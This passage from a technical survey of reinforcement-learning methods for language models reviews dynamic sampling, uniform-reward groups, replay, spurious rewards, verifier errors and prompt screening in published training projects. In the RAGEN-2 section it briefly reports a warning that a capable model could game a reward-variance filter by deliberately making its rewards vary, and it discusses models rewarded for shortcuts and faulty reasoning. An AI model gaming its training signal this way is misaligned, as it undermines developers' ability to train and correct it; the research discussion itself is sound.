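If the estimate is 0.75, a failure has an advantage of −0.75 and a success has +0.25. On a prompt the model has never solved, the estimate is close to zero, so another failure also has an advantage close to zero. SPO then normalizes advantages across the batch. Old results lose weight in the estimate faster when the model has changed more. The estimate also excludes the new rollout, so subtracting the estimate does not bias the average update.

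An accurate baseline of this kind should give a modest benefit. With it, eight rollouts contribute ∇p to the expected update, compared with 7/8 of ∇p under Dr. GRPO. After allowing for noise, this is equivalent to using about one-seventh more rollouts.

Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, using five competition benchmarks. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0% with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO. With a majority vote over 32 answers, SPO did better, reaching 63.8% against 60.4% for GRPO. SPO also favors prompts with pass rates near one half, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

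### What off-policy data does to the update

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just generated, and off-policy when the answers come from an earlier version or another model. An off-policy update reflects what the model that generated the answers tends to do. For example, if an earlier version used an approach in 20% of its answers and the current one uses it in 5%, the approach is four times as common in the old answers as in new ones.

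The importance weight that corrects for this is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, or 0.25 in the example. For a long answer, this weight is a product of thousands of per-token ratios and can become extremely large or small, so training systems usually weight tokens separately and cap the weights, which introduces some bias.

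Weights can't fully correct for selective storage either. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) object in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* that a store of correct answers is not a random sample of the earlier model's answers. They add that when a group mixes old and new answers, its mean reward no longer measures any one model's pass rate.

Some off-policy training is normal, as in *DAPO*'s later updates on each batch, and it can work well. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, 2026) found that off-policy GRPO matched or significantly outperformed the on-policy version. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the belief that group-relative methods tolerate little off-policy data.

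### Adding a correct answer to an all-wrong group

*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called AR3PO, which samples answers to each prompt in stages and stops once one is correct, so hard prompts get more attempts. If no answer is correct after the last stage, AR3PO replaces one wrong answer with a stored correct answer to the same prompt, if there is one, and recomputes the advantages as it would for any group with one correct answer.

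In one version, the model trains on all eight answers, which restores the comparison between correct and incorrect answers. In the other, the stored answer is used only to compute the advantages, and the model trains on the seven failures, which all receive the same penalty. This second version avoids the harm that all-wrong groups caused under plain Reinforce, possibly because it acts only on prompts the model has solved before, where a failure is more informative than on a prompt it has never solved.

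The penalty-only version scored 43.1% on average with Qwen2.5-7B. The version that trains on the stored answer scored 42.8%, or 41.8% with ordinary importance weights. Restoring the full comparison by training on the stored answer therefore brought no clear advantage over the history-based penalty alone.

GRPO scored 42.2% and DAPO 42.9% in the same setting. AR3PO sampled an average of 5.7 answers per prompt, against eight for GRPO, so it did slightly better than GRPO with 29% fewer rollouts. DAPO used 4.2 times as many rollouts as AR3PO, but that DAPO configuration always drew three times as many prompts as it trained on, even when it needed fewer. A drawback of early stopping is that it produces more all-correct groups, which AR3PO does nothing to recover. At a pass rate of 0.8, four answers are all correct 41% of the time, compared with 17% for eight.

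If the model has never solved a prompt, the correct answer must come from another source. *PVPO* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model attempt the prompts that a reference version of the smaller model never solved. When the larger model succeeded, its solution replaced one of the smaller model's rollouts during training. *PVPO* also removed prompts that the reference version always solved.

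PVPO replaces the group's mean reward with the reference version's average reward on the prompt, which is zero if the reference version never solved it. The published formula then gives the inserted solution an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer an advantage of 0. The update therefore only imitates the larger model, even though the group contains both correct and wrong answers. GRPO's formula would give the wrong answers negative advantages.

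On five mathematics benchmarks, PVPO averaged 41.3% with a 7B model, against 38.8% for GRPO and 39.9% for DAPO. In a separate test on questions that require several searches, the new baseline raised accuracy from 56.8% to 58.3%. Removing easy prompts and inserting solutions then raised it to 61.0%, but these two changes were only tested together.

Other methods keep the larger model's text out of the update. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts one correct answer from a larger model and one wrong answer from the small model into a new prompt, without labeling them. The small model then generates a new group of answers to that prompt, so any comparison is between its own answers, though the prompt is easier than the original. In *RePO* (2026), the model rewrites an outside solution in its own style before the solution joins the group, which makes the solution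 less off-policy.

### Replaying whole mixed groups

Group Prioritized Off-Policy Optimization (POPO), the method of Mao and colleagues, drops uniform groups instead of trying to learn from them, and replaces them with the most recent mixed groups from earlier steps. Each replayed group keeps its correct and incorrect answers, all from the same version of the model, so they can still be compared with each other. Storing only mixed groups is less of a problem than storing only correct answers, because the uniform groups would have contributed zero.

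POPO multiplies the loss on each replayed token by its importance weight, and limits further changes relative to the current model instead of the old one. Training collapsed without the weights, and also when POPO replayed groups at random from a store ten times as large. Recent groups are safer because the model has changed less since it generated them.

| Training task | GRPO | POPO | DAPO | DAPO's rollouts relative to POPO's |
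|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 51.6% | 60.4% | 61.5% | 4.3 times |
| Geometry with images, 3B | 44.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 2.9 times |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 53.8% | 55.1% | 55.1% | About 3 times |
| Mathematics, 7B | 61.7% | 63.3% | 63.2% | About 3 times |

POPO used as many rollouts as GRPO and came within about a point of DAPO on every task. If 40% of groups are mixed, POPO trains on each mixed group 2.5 times on average, while DAPO generates 2.5 groups for each one it keeps. Reusing recent mixed groups therefore worked nearly as well as generating new ones, at least for models of this size.

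Further tests on Countdown indicate that POPO's gain comes from the mixed groups. Dropping uniform groups without replacing them worked only marginally better than GRPO. Filling the batch with recent groups, both mixed and uniform, worked much worse than POPO. A GRPO run that made extra passes over its own mixed groups would show whether POPO's gain comes from steadier updates or from more training on each useful answer.

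### Gains at equal rollouts

| Method and model | What the method adds to a uniform group | Rollouts relative to GRPO | GRPO's accuracy | Method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ZVP, 8B | A reward or penalty scaled by token entropy | Equal | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| LENS, 8B | A comparison of confidence, in all-wrong groups | Equal | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| AR3PO, 7B | A past success on the same prompt | 29% fewer | 42.2% | 43.1% |
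| PVPO, 7B | A larger model's solution | Equal in training, plus preliminary sampling by two models | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| POPO, 7B | Nothing; a recent mixed group takes its place | Equal | 61.7% | 63.3% |

These gains are not directly comparable because the models, training data and benchmarks differ. RL-ZVP's gain is the largest, but it comes from the setting with the most uniform groups and therefore the weakest GRPO baseline. Mao and colleagues did not include RL-ZVP among their baselines. Comparing it with POPO on the same data would test whether uniform groups add anything beyond what a second pass over recent mixed groups provides. The GRPO baseline would need a tuned learning rate, since Singh and colleagues found that this tuning alone could erase a filter's lead. The baseline could also use its rollouts for larger groups, which is another way to find rare successes.

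## Training experiments in which reward varies for other reasons

Dynamic sampling keeps any group whose rewards differ, whether the difference comes from better reasoning in some rollouts or from chance, a verifier error or a lucky guess. In experiments, choosing prompts by how much their rewards varied worked well when the rewards were reliable and stopped helping when the variation was mostly random.

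### Random and incorrect rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
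| Incorrect label | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward works like the coin flip in the earlier example, and DAPO's filter would keep nearly all of its groups. Accuracy also rose, though more slowly, when each rollout had only a 0.1% chance of reward. At that rate, about 1.6% of groups of 16 are mixed, so dynamic sampling would generate about 63 groups for each one it kept, and the reward differences in the resulting batch would be entirely random.

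Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct labels, and spurious rewards also nearly always failed to improve the Llama models.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to code reasoning, the model's habit of writing Python in its answers without being able to run it. The starting model did this in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

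Answers with code might have been more accurate only because code was more common on easy problems, so another experiment forced Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same sentence cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%. Code reasoning therefore does help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a random reward can't have taught the model this, so something else in training made code more common.

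### Clipping and contamination

One possible explanation for the effect of random rewards is clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fifth, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't grow by a fifth, so only the lower limit affects it. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the decreases for high-probability tokens and none of the increases, so the model does more of what it already tends to do.

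When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards gave no robust improvement over 650 steps, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they give clipping as the main explanation for the gains from random rewards and add that these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it. That ratio doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because even a small bias could accumulate over many updates, while the unclipped part pushes in random directions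 that cancel. The conflicting accuracy results are the stronger objection, and they leave the role of clipping unsettled.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. If n of the G rollouts are correct, an accurate verifier gives the correct ones a total advantage of n(G − n)/G before division by the standard deviation. They show that random rewards reduce this total by n(G − n)/G on average, with a variance of n(G − n)/(4G). The variance is smaller when most answers are correct, which would explain why strong models train more smoothly. But the average reduction equals the original total, so correct answers keep no advantage on average, however accurate the model is, and the formula doesn't explain why models improve.

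They also found gains outside the usual Qwen models. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. They take this as evidence against contamination, which would mean the model saw the test problems before training. But they also report signs that both this model's base model and its teacher had seen MATH-500.

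The evidence of contamination in Qwen is strong. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model reproduced the rest of none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

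Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards didn't reliably improve it, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed its ability. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways too, but a result from Shao and colleagues also suggests that memorization contributes to the gains from random rewards. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the AIME 2024 competition, while on AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data, the gains from rewards other than ground truth ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

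Part of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that the base model scores much higher without the official chat template, and that training largely raises its score with the template to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim better reasoning should at least show that the trained model outperforms the base model prompted with a few worked examples.

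Contamination explains why the model had memorized answers to retrieve, but not why random rewards would make it retrieve them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause inside the network and describes particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Clipping and contamination could both contribute.

These results also test Rad and colleagues' prediction that accuracy falls when a verifier accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones. The result with inverted rewards on arithmetic fits this prediction, but the result with incorrect labels does not, because accuracy rose by 24 points even though correct answers earned nothing. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels were close to the right answer, so the reward still favored largely correct reasoning. Rad and colleagues' model can't represent this because it divides answers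 only into good and bad.

Higher accuracy on a Qwen2.5-Math model is weak evidence of the quality of the reward. For research on filtering, it is safer to compare against an unfiltered run of the same model, and safer still to repeat the comparison on another model family, as Xiong and colleagues did with Llama.

### Verifier errors among the kept prompts

Suppose a model always solves a prompt, but the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers at random. All eight rollouts in a group pass with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the other 57% of groups are mixed. Dynamic sampling keeps these mixed groups, although with an accurate verifier it would drop every group from this prompt. Most of the kept groups have a single rejected answer, which gets an advantage of −2.65 despite being as good as the others. These penalties cancel over many groups, so they only add noise to training.

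A verifier error that depends on the form of the answer is worse. If the verifier rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, and the model writes the decimal in 10% of its rollouts, 57% of groups are again mixed. Reward in these groups depends only on notation, so training on them teaches the model to write fractions.

These groups make up a larger share of the batch as the model improves. The next table assumes groups of eight, random rejections, and prompts that the model solves always, never or half the time.

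| Stage of training | Always solved | Never solved | Solved half the time | Kept groups that are only noise, 1% wrongly rejected | Kept groups that are only noise, 10% wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2% | 13% |
| Late | 60% | 20% | 20% | 19% | 63% |

In the late case with 10% errors, these groups make up 34% of the groups the system generates and 63% of those it keeps. Filtering raises their share of the batch but not their influence relative to the useful groups, because the groups it removes contribute nothing to the update.

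Other design choices do change that proportion. Keeping only groups with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 drops those with a single rejection and lowers the figure from 63% to 38%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, also helps. A group with one rejection in eight adds as much noise variance as an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% as much under Dr. GRPO.

Wrongly accepted answers matter most on hard prompts. If a model solves a prompt 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 1% of incorrect answers, about half the rewarded rollouts are wrong. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that wrongly given rewards hurt training more than wrongly withheld ones, though it studied agents in simulated environments that learned from the scores of vision-language models.

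If a prompt's reference answer is wrong and the model never produces that answer, all its rollouts fail and the filter correctly drops the prompt. But if 10% of rollouts make the same mistake as the reference, 57% of groups of eight are mixed, so the filter keeps them and training reinforces the mistake. The majority-vote reward came within two points of ground truth, but this is weak evidence that label errors do little harm, because the same model gained 24 points from labels that were all wrong.

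Prompts that the model answers by guessing also pass the filter easily. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so 90% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. On a true-or-false question, its pass rate is 50%, which many prompt-selection methods aim for.

### Reward variance as a measure of signal in agents

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested reward variance as a measure of useful signal. They trained language models on single-turn problems and as agents that act over several turns. They found a failure they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still varies between attempts but hardly depends on the problem.

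Entropy, the usual measure of variety, misses this failure. The total variety of the reasoning Z splits into a part that depends on the input X and a part that doesn't:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

In template collapse, the first part, the mutual information, shrinks while the second stays high. To estimate the first part, Wang and colleagues computed the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch, then counted how often the prompt that produced it gave the highest probability. With pure templates, this would happen one time in eight in a batch of eight prompts. Across their runs, the best measure of this kind correlated at 0.39 with task success, while entropy had a slightly negative correlation.

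They blame low reward variance, which lets the KL penalty and entropy bonus dominate the update. He and colleagues argued the same for groups with uniform rewards. Wang and colleagues measured both terms and found that each contributed about the same amount to the update on every prompt, regardless of how much the prompt's rewards varied.

Their filter ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, it keeps the first two. This is much stricter than dropping only uniform groups. In one experiment, the filter kept an average of 3.2 of eight prompts.

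The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's best success rate during training, first without the filter and then with it. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and in FrozenLake the agent crosses a slippery grid.

| Task | PPO | DAPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% to 28.9% | 16.2% to 21.3% | 12.1% to 21.1% | 12.1% to 11.7% |
| FrozenLake | 67.0% to 77.9% | 66.8% to 68.9% | 70.9% to 67.9% | 23.2% to 23.8% |
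| MetaMathQA | 92.6% to 93.2% | 90.8% to 93.6% | 91.2% to 92.4% | 91.2% to 92.6% |
| Countdown | 97.9% to 97.9% | 95.7% to 97.3% | 95.7% to 97.9% | 96.5% to 97.9% |
| Average change, in points | +6.9 | +2.9 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

(The paper reports an average of +3.7 for GRPO, which doesn't match its figures for the four tasks.)

PPO gained the most from the filter. This fits the earlier results for Reinforce, because without a group baseline, a group with identical rewards can still change the model. The filter consistently improved PPO's success on Sokoban, but the exact gains are uncertain because the paper's tables give different success rates, apparently for the same setup. These range from 12.9% to 17% without the filter and from 23.6% to 38% with it.

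A further experiment on Sokoban supports selecting prompts by reward variance. Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts in each batch by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. The models trained on the two quarters with the most variance had success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, and the other two had 10.7% and 11.0%. Moves in Sokoban have fixed results, so differences in reward reflect what the agent did.

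In FrozenLake, the agent can slip and move in an unintended direction. Wang and colleagues varied this randomness from 0% to 100%. The filter had a clear lead up to 50%, but the lead disappeared at 80% to 100%. This is the most direct evidence here that selecting for variation in reward stops helping when chance causes most of that variation.

They also offer a theorem on estimation error. Let S be the set of n groups that the filter keeps, and v_i the noise variance of group i's gradient. The expected squared error of the filtered average is then

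$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_S - g_S \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \in S} v_i$$

The paper concludes that dropping noisy groups lowers the error. Its formula is correct, but dropping groups also reduces n, the number of groups. If every group has noise variance v, keeping three of eight raises the error from v/8 to v/3. The error falls only if each dropped group has more than about 3.7 times the noise variance of a kept one.

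The case for the filter is stronger when noise is compared with signal. If the five dropped groups carry no signal, including them shrinks the average signal as well as adding noise. If they are also as noisy as the kept groups, dropping them cuts the ratio of noise variance to squared signal to three-eighths of its former value. Under GRPO, uniform groups add neither signal nor noise to the reward term, so dropping them leaves this ratio unchanged.

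Wang and colleagues say that the filtered average is generally a biased estimate of the original gradient. Unlike dynamic sampling, their filter also drops groups with moderate variance, so it changes the direction of the average update as well as its length. They also warn that a capable model could game the filter by deliberately making its rewards vary.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

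Even a perfect verifier of final answers rewards faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ask when training on such rewards still favors sound reasoning. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after faulty reasoning, and c the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large mixed group, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

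$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

The difference α − β measures how much reward depends on sound reasoning. If 30% of rollouts reason soundly, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, about 44% of the rewarded rollouts contain faulty reasoning, and each gets an advantage of +1.04. Sound reasoning still has a higher average advantage (+0.84) than faulty reasoning (−0.36), because faulty reasoning fails more often.

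The theorem assumes that α is larger than β. That should hold for most mathematics problems, but not when the model can guess the answer or recall it from memory. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training. It could also rise, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model reached it through better reasoning or a better shortcut. If β reaches α, training no longer favors sound reasoning, and the filter can't detect this as long as some answers are still wrong. If both reach 1, the filter drops the prompt however bad the reasoning is, but a reward based only on answers couldn't have corrected the reasoning anyway.

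Wen and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning in each solution, and confirmed by hand that the judge was reliable. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO* with its base model, counting a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both sound reasoning and the right answer. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This result suggests that training with dynamic sampling is compatible with better reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the filter contributed, because there was no unfiltered model for comparison.

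### When outcome rewards teach the right steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, apply a similar analysis to single steps. In their model, each step of a solution is a choice among a few operations, and training uses only successful rollouts. Whether an operation becomes more likely depends on its task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{operation chosen})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{operation not chosen})}$$

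Training favors the operation when ρ is above 1, or equivalently, when the contingency is positive. If ρ exceeds 1 by some fixed margin for every correct step, the model learns the whole solution in a number of updates that grows with the square of the solution's length.

Some problems give almost no margin. Suppose the model must multiply a hidden subset of 20 numbers, each +1 or −1, deciding for each one whether to include it. If any decision is wrong, the result is still right half the time, so a correct decision helps only if the other 19 are also correct. For a model that decides at random, ρ is 1 + 1/2¹⁹, about two parts in a million above 1. Its pass rate is one half, and 99% of its groups of eight are mixed. A filter would therefore rate this prompt as ideal, although the model would learn almost nothing from it.

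In other cases outcome rewards teach a shortcut. Barzilai and colleagues construct an example with two equally common prompts, where the answer is two digits, each 1 or 2. The answer 1, 1 is correct for both prompts, and 2, 2 is also accepted for the first. The model initially writes 1 with the same probability at each step for both prompts. If that probability is above 1/3, the model learns to write 1, 1 and solves both prompts. If it is below 1/3, the model learns to write 2, 2, which always solves the first prompt and never the second. All the answers in a group then receive the same reward, so dynamic sampling would leave nothing to train on.

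The choice of filter can determine which answer the model learns. Dr. GRPO's threshold is 1/3 with or without dynamic sampling. By the weights derived earlier, GRPO with groups of eight lowers the threshold to about 0.31 because it gives extra weight to the harder second prompt. Keeping only groups with two to six correct rollouts raises it to about 0.38. Near these thresholds, the second prompt has a pass rate of roughly 0.1, so this filter discards more than half of that prompt's mixed groups, which are the only groups in which the shortcut fails.

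## Reports from datasets and large training projects

Technical reports on trained models show how often uniform groups occur and what developers do about them. They seldom show that a filter improved a model, because a large project usually trains its final model once and changes many settings between runs. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) trains a model to find details in large images. It acknowledges that its runs can't show whether filtering itself improved speed or accuracy, because the filtered and unfiltered runs also differed in other ways.

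### How common uniform groups are

Big-Math, a public collection of mathematics problems, is the largest dataset with suitable figures. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each of 215,608 problems 64 times, and Bay and Yearick used the resulting pass rates to calculate the share of groups that would be uniform.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

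These figures come from a fixed model, not a training run. Drawing real groups from the recorded attempts gave almost the same results: 43% of groups were uniform at a group size of eight, and 30% at 16.

In 64 attempts at each problem, the model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick call this 11.2% irreducible, meaning no group size would make these problems useful. That claim is too strong, because a model with a true pass rate of 2% on a problem has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

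The table also shows that a screen with few attempts is unreliable. After four attempts, 59% of problems look always or never solved, but only 32% still do after 16. Nearly half of the problems that a four-attempt screen rejects would therefore have both successes and failures after 12 more attempts.

Other projects report the shares of always-solved or never-solved prompts in their own data. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a multimodal model whose developers screened each prompt with four responses. In *LongZero* (2026), models write questions about long texts and then try to answer them to find the ones they sometimes get right. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tracked uniform groups while training models to call software tools.

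| Project | Task | Basis of the figure | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* | Mathematics | Screen before training | 74% |
| *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* | Perception of images and text | Screen before training | 44% |
| *LongZero* | Long texts, Qwen3-8B | Screen before training | 87% |
| *LongZero* | Long texts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Screen before training | 82% |
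| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling | Groups during training | About 80% |
| *Visual Parallel Search* | Image search | 800 groups in an unfiltered run | 40% |

The share depends on how well the data match the model, so no single value is typical. The tool-calling figure is striking because the developers had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model.

The balance between always-solved and never-solved prompts also varies. In the image-search run, 35.5% of groups were all correct and only 4.75% were all wrong. A separate screen for the same project removed 759 always-solved prompts and 16 never-solved ones. By contrast, Le and colleagues' 8B model initially failed almost every prompt in *DAPO*'s dataset.

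### Why the share changes during training

Suppose training raises a prompt's pass rate from 0.02 to 0.3 and then to 0.98. With groups of eight, the chance of a uniform group falls from 85% to 6%, then returns to 85%. As training proceeds, a weak model on hard problems may therefore produce fewer uniform groups at first, while a model that already solves most of its problems will produce more.

*DAPO* plots the share of prompts with every answer correct, so its curve shows only the second half of this process. Bay and Yearick reproduced the curve's general shape by shifting the Big-Math pass rates upward, but a generic leveling-off curve fitted the data better, so their fit is weak evidence for their account. In their simulation, the uniform share rose toward 100%, but a real model may never solve some of its prompts.

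Liu and colleagues found that if all of a prompt's rollouts were correct in one pass through the data, its rollouts in the next pass were also all correct more than 80% of the time for single-turn tasks and 90% for multi-turn tasks. This held for most of training. Their system therefore skips prompts whose rollouts were all correct in the last one or two passes. It keeps prompts whose rollouts were all wrong, so they can contribute once the model begins to solve them.

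Hard prompts contribute to training less often than easy ones, but they may still contribute. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, hard prompts that the model failed to learn produced mixed groups in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. A complete lack of updates therefore can't explain the failure to learn. The few correct answers may have been poor examples to learn from, but the experimenters could not check because they had not saved them.

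### Screening before training

Motif Technologies screened its data once for *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), using five rollouts per prompt from the model it was about to train. It kept mathematics and code prompts with pass rates above 0 and up to 0.8, which removed only prompts the model solved every time or never, as PRIME's band did with four rollouts. The upper limit for instruction following was 0.4, which kept only prompts with one or two correct answers in five.

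Motif chose screening to avoid the extra generation that dynamic sampling needs during training. However, screening permanently removes any prompt it rejects by mistake. For example, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1 has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts and being removed.

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, also preferred screening for efficiency. For the first version of their agent, they kept prompts that the model answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. The second version started from a stronger model, so they tightened the rule to 1 to 6 of 8, which also drops prompts that the model almost always solves. After 160 training steps, they screened more data with the partly trained model and trained on that data for the last 40 steps. This makes the difficulty estimates less outdated without having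 to discard groups at every step.

Because web searches made full attempts expensive, they had a larger model answer each web question 32 times from memory and kept the questions it got right less than 30% of the time. This removes questions that need no search, but it doesn't show that the agent can ever answer the rest.

Mistral addressed the problem of wrongly rejected hard prompts in *Magistral* (2025). Its developers started with 501,000 correctly formatted mathematics problems and screened them twice:

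1. An existing model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times. The developers removed problems it never solved or solved very often.
2. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems with reinforcement learning.
3. This stronger model attempted the entire original set, again 16 times per problem. The developers removed the easiest problems and those it still couldn't solve.
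4. They also removed problems on which most answers agreed with one another but not with the reference answer.

About 38,000 problems remained, under 8% of the set. The second pass mattered because filtering with the first model alone would have removed many difficult but solvable problems.

The last step catches wrong reference answers that a pass-rate filter misses because a few rollouts happen to match them. It also removes valid problems when most of the model's answers make the same mistake.

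Never-solved prompts are often faulty too. Developers inspecting the data for *LongZero* found that many questions the model consistently failed were defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing. Removing questions the model always fails mainly saves rollouts, since their advantages are zero anyway.

### Filtering and curricula during training

Many projects screen prompts before training and filter them again during training. For the 7B version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, developers sampled eight answers per prompt and removed prompts with six or more correct answers (a pass rate above 62.5%). The screen had no lower limit, so it kept never-solved prompts. The developers lacked the time and compute to run a new screen for the 32B version, so they reused the 7B model's data and relied on active sampling,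 a version of dynamic sampling that runs continuously.

With active sampling, generation and training run in parallel, so the system can request replacements as it discards groups instead of drawing a large surplus in advance.

Filtering is less effective for chat prompts, which make up about a fifth of the *Olmo 3* reasoning data. A language model scores these answers anywhere from 0 to 1, so slight differences in score can let a group of equally good answers pass the filter.

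Discarding rollouts wastes more compute on some tasks than on others. *Olmo 3*'s reasoning answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and its developers estimate that generating them took about five times as much compute as training for the 32B model and 14 times as much for the 7B model. In the tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues, the update took three to five times as much compute as generation. Dropping uniform groups before the update saves a lot of compute in that setting, even though generating the rollouts has already used some.

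For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA removed prompts that the starting model always solved. It then followed a planned curriculum, choosing prompts from a bell-shaped distribution of pass rates whose center moved from easy to hard during training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same kind of curriculum, with 16 rollouts per prompt.

*Magistral* also made the data harder as training progressed, by removing fully solved problems and adding back some that had earlier been too difficult. *TRON* (2026), which trains models on generated visual puzzles, adjusts difficulty automatically. It decides whether to raise a puzzle's level from the latest 32 rollouts at that level. It drops groups of eight rollouts that all receive the same reward from the update but still counts them in this decision, because an all-correct group is good evidence that the puzzles have become too easy.

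The table gives thresholds as numbers of correct answers where possible, because bands that look different can amount to the same rule.

| Project | Stage | Prompts or groups kept | Rollouts per prompt | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | During training | 1 to 15 correct | 16 | Keep the batch full and its gradient less noisy |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | Before training | 1 to 4 correct; 1 or 2 for instruction following | 5 in the screen | Avoid the generation cost of dynamic sampling |
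| Deng and colleagues, first version | Before training | 1 to 15 correct, except web questions | 16 in the screen, 8 in training | Avoid the generation cost of dynamic sampling |
| Deng and colleagues, second version | Before training and after step 160 | 1 to 6 correct in the first screen, except web questions | 8 in the screen and in training | Match difficulty to a stronger model |
| *Magistral* | Before and during training | Intermediate pass rates, then groups with unequal rewards | 16 in each screen | Find hard but solvable problems; reduce noise |
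| *Olmo 3* | Before and during training | At most 5 correct, then groups with unequal rewards | 8 in the screen | Remove easy prompts; keep the batch full |
| *TRON* | During training | 1 to 7 correct | 8 | Remove uninformative groups |

These recipes come from developers who publish their methods, so they may not reflect how the leading closed models are trained. *DAPO* complained in March 2025 that OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's R1 report had concealed key training details. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory filters uniform groups, or at what stage.

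### Widening the sampling

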